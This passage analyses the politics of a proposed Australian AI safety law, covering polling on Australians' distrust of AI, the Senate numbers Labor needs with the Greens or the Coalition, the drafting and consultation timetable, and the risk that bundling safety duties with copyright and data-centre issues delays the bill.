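Australians were unusually suspicious of AI well before the breach. Between November 2024 and January 2025, researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 per country. Among Australians, 77% thought AI regulation was necessary, and 30% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. Only 30% thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

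These figures suggest that voters will not punish Labor for regulating AI, but they are weaker evidence of support for this plan. Respondents were asked about AI regulation in general, which could cover anything from deepfakes to job losses, and they did not have to weigh it against any drawbacks. A better guide would be a poll on whether people would accept new models arriving three months late in exchange for outside testing.

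The breach may have increased support for the plan, and The Straits Times reported in November that AI companies faced a growing local backlash over their ethics and data centres. But many people who object to data centres are worried about electricity and water, which Albanese's six safety duties would not address.

### The votes and the timetable

Labor won 94 of the 150 seats in the House of Representatives in May 2025, so it can pass a bill there without votes from other parties, even if a few of its own members dissent. The Senate has 76 members, and a bill needs 39 votes if everyone is present, because a tied vote fails. Labor had 28 senators after the election and gained a 29th in June 2025, when Dorinda Cox left the Greens to join it. The table shows the numbers after that move.

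| Group | Senators | Total with Labor's 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 27 | 56 |
| Greens | 10 | 39 |
| One Nation | 4 | 33 |
| Independents and small parties, including David Pocock and Fatima Payman | 6 | 35 |

On these numbers, Labor can pass the bill with the Coalition or the Greens. Without either, it would need all ten remaining senators, which is very unlikely because One Nation and the independents agree on so little. Pocock and Payman can't give Labor a majority by themselves, but they can still influence the bill by proposing amendments and embarrassing ministers, as Payman did by getting the Medicare emails published.

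Labor could pass the bill with either the Greens or the Coalition, and the resulting laws would probably differ. The Greens would probably ask for an independent regulator, larger penalties and protection for ordinary users. The Coalition would probably ask for lower compliance costs and fewer powers. The bill fails only if both vote against it. Labor abandoned a bill on online misinformation in November 2024 because it could not find a majority. The Coalition saw that bill as a threat to free speech, and the Greens thought it was badly designed.

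The Office of AI is responsible for the policy, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel normally drafts the bill. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to consult industries, states and territories first, Broome Advertiser reported. After a National Cabinet meeting with state and territory leaders, he told reporters that they would "work together to form" the national AI laws, which the federal Parliament would legislate early in 2027. The states matter most for data centres, because they control planning and much of the water supply. The safety duties depend far less on the states, because the Constitution lets the federal Parliament make laws about foreign and trading corporations.

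Once the government introduces the bill, the Senate will probably send it to a committee for an inquiry, which usually takes weeks or months. In the law firm briefing *From patchwork to playbook*, Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) expected the Joint Select Committee's recommendations to influence AI regulation for years. Senators could draw amendments from those 40-odd recommendations. The next federal election is not due until 2028, so Labor has time to negotiate, but the bill will lapse if it has not passed when Parliament dissolves for the election.

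The biggest danger to the safety duties may be the rest of the AI Standards. Copyright, electricity and water have richer and better organised interest groups on each side than incident reporting does. If the government puts everything in one bill, a senator who wants a safety regulator but opposes a copyright licence may have to vote against both, and the dispute between publishers and AI companies could delay the regulator by a year. A separate safety bill would avoid this, but Labor might resist it because a popular safety measure can help get an unpopular copyright compromise through the Senate.
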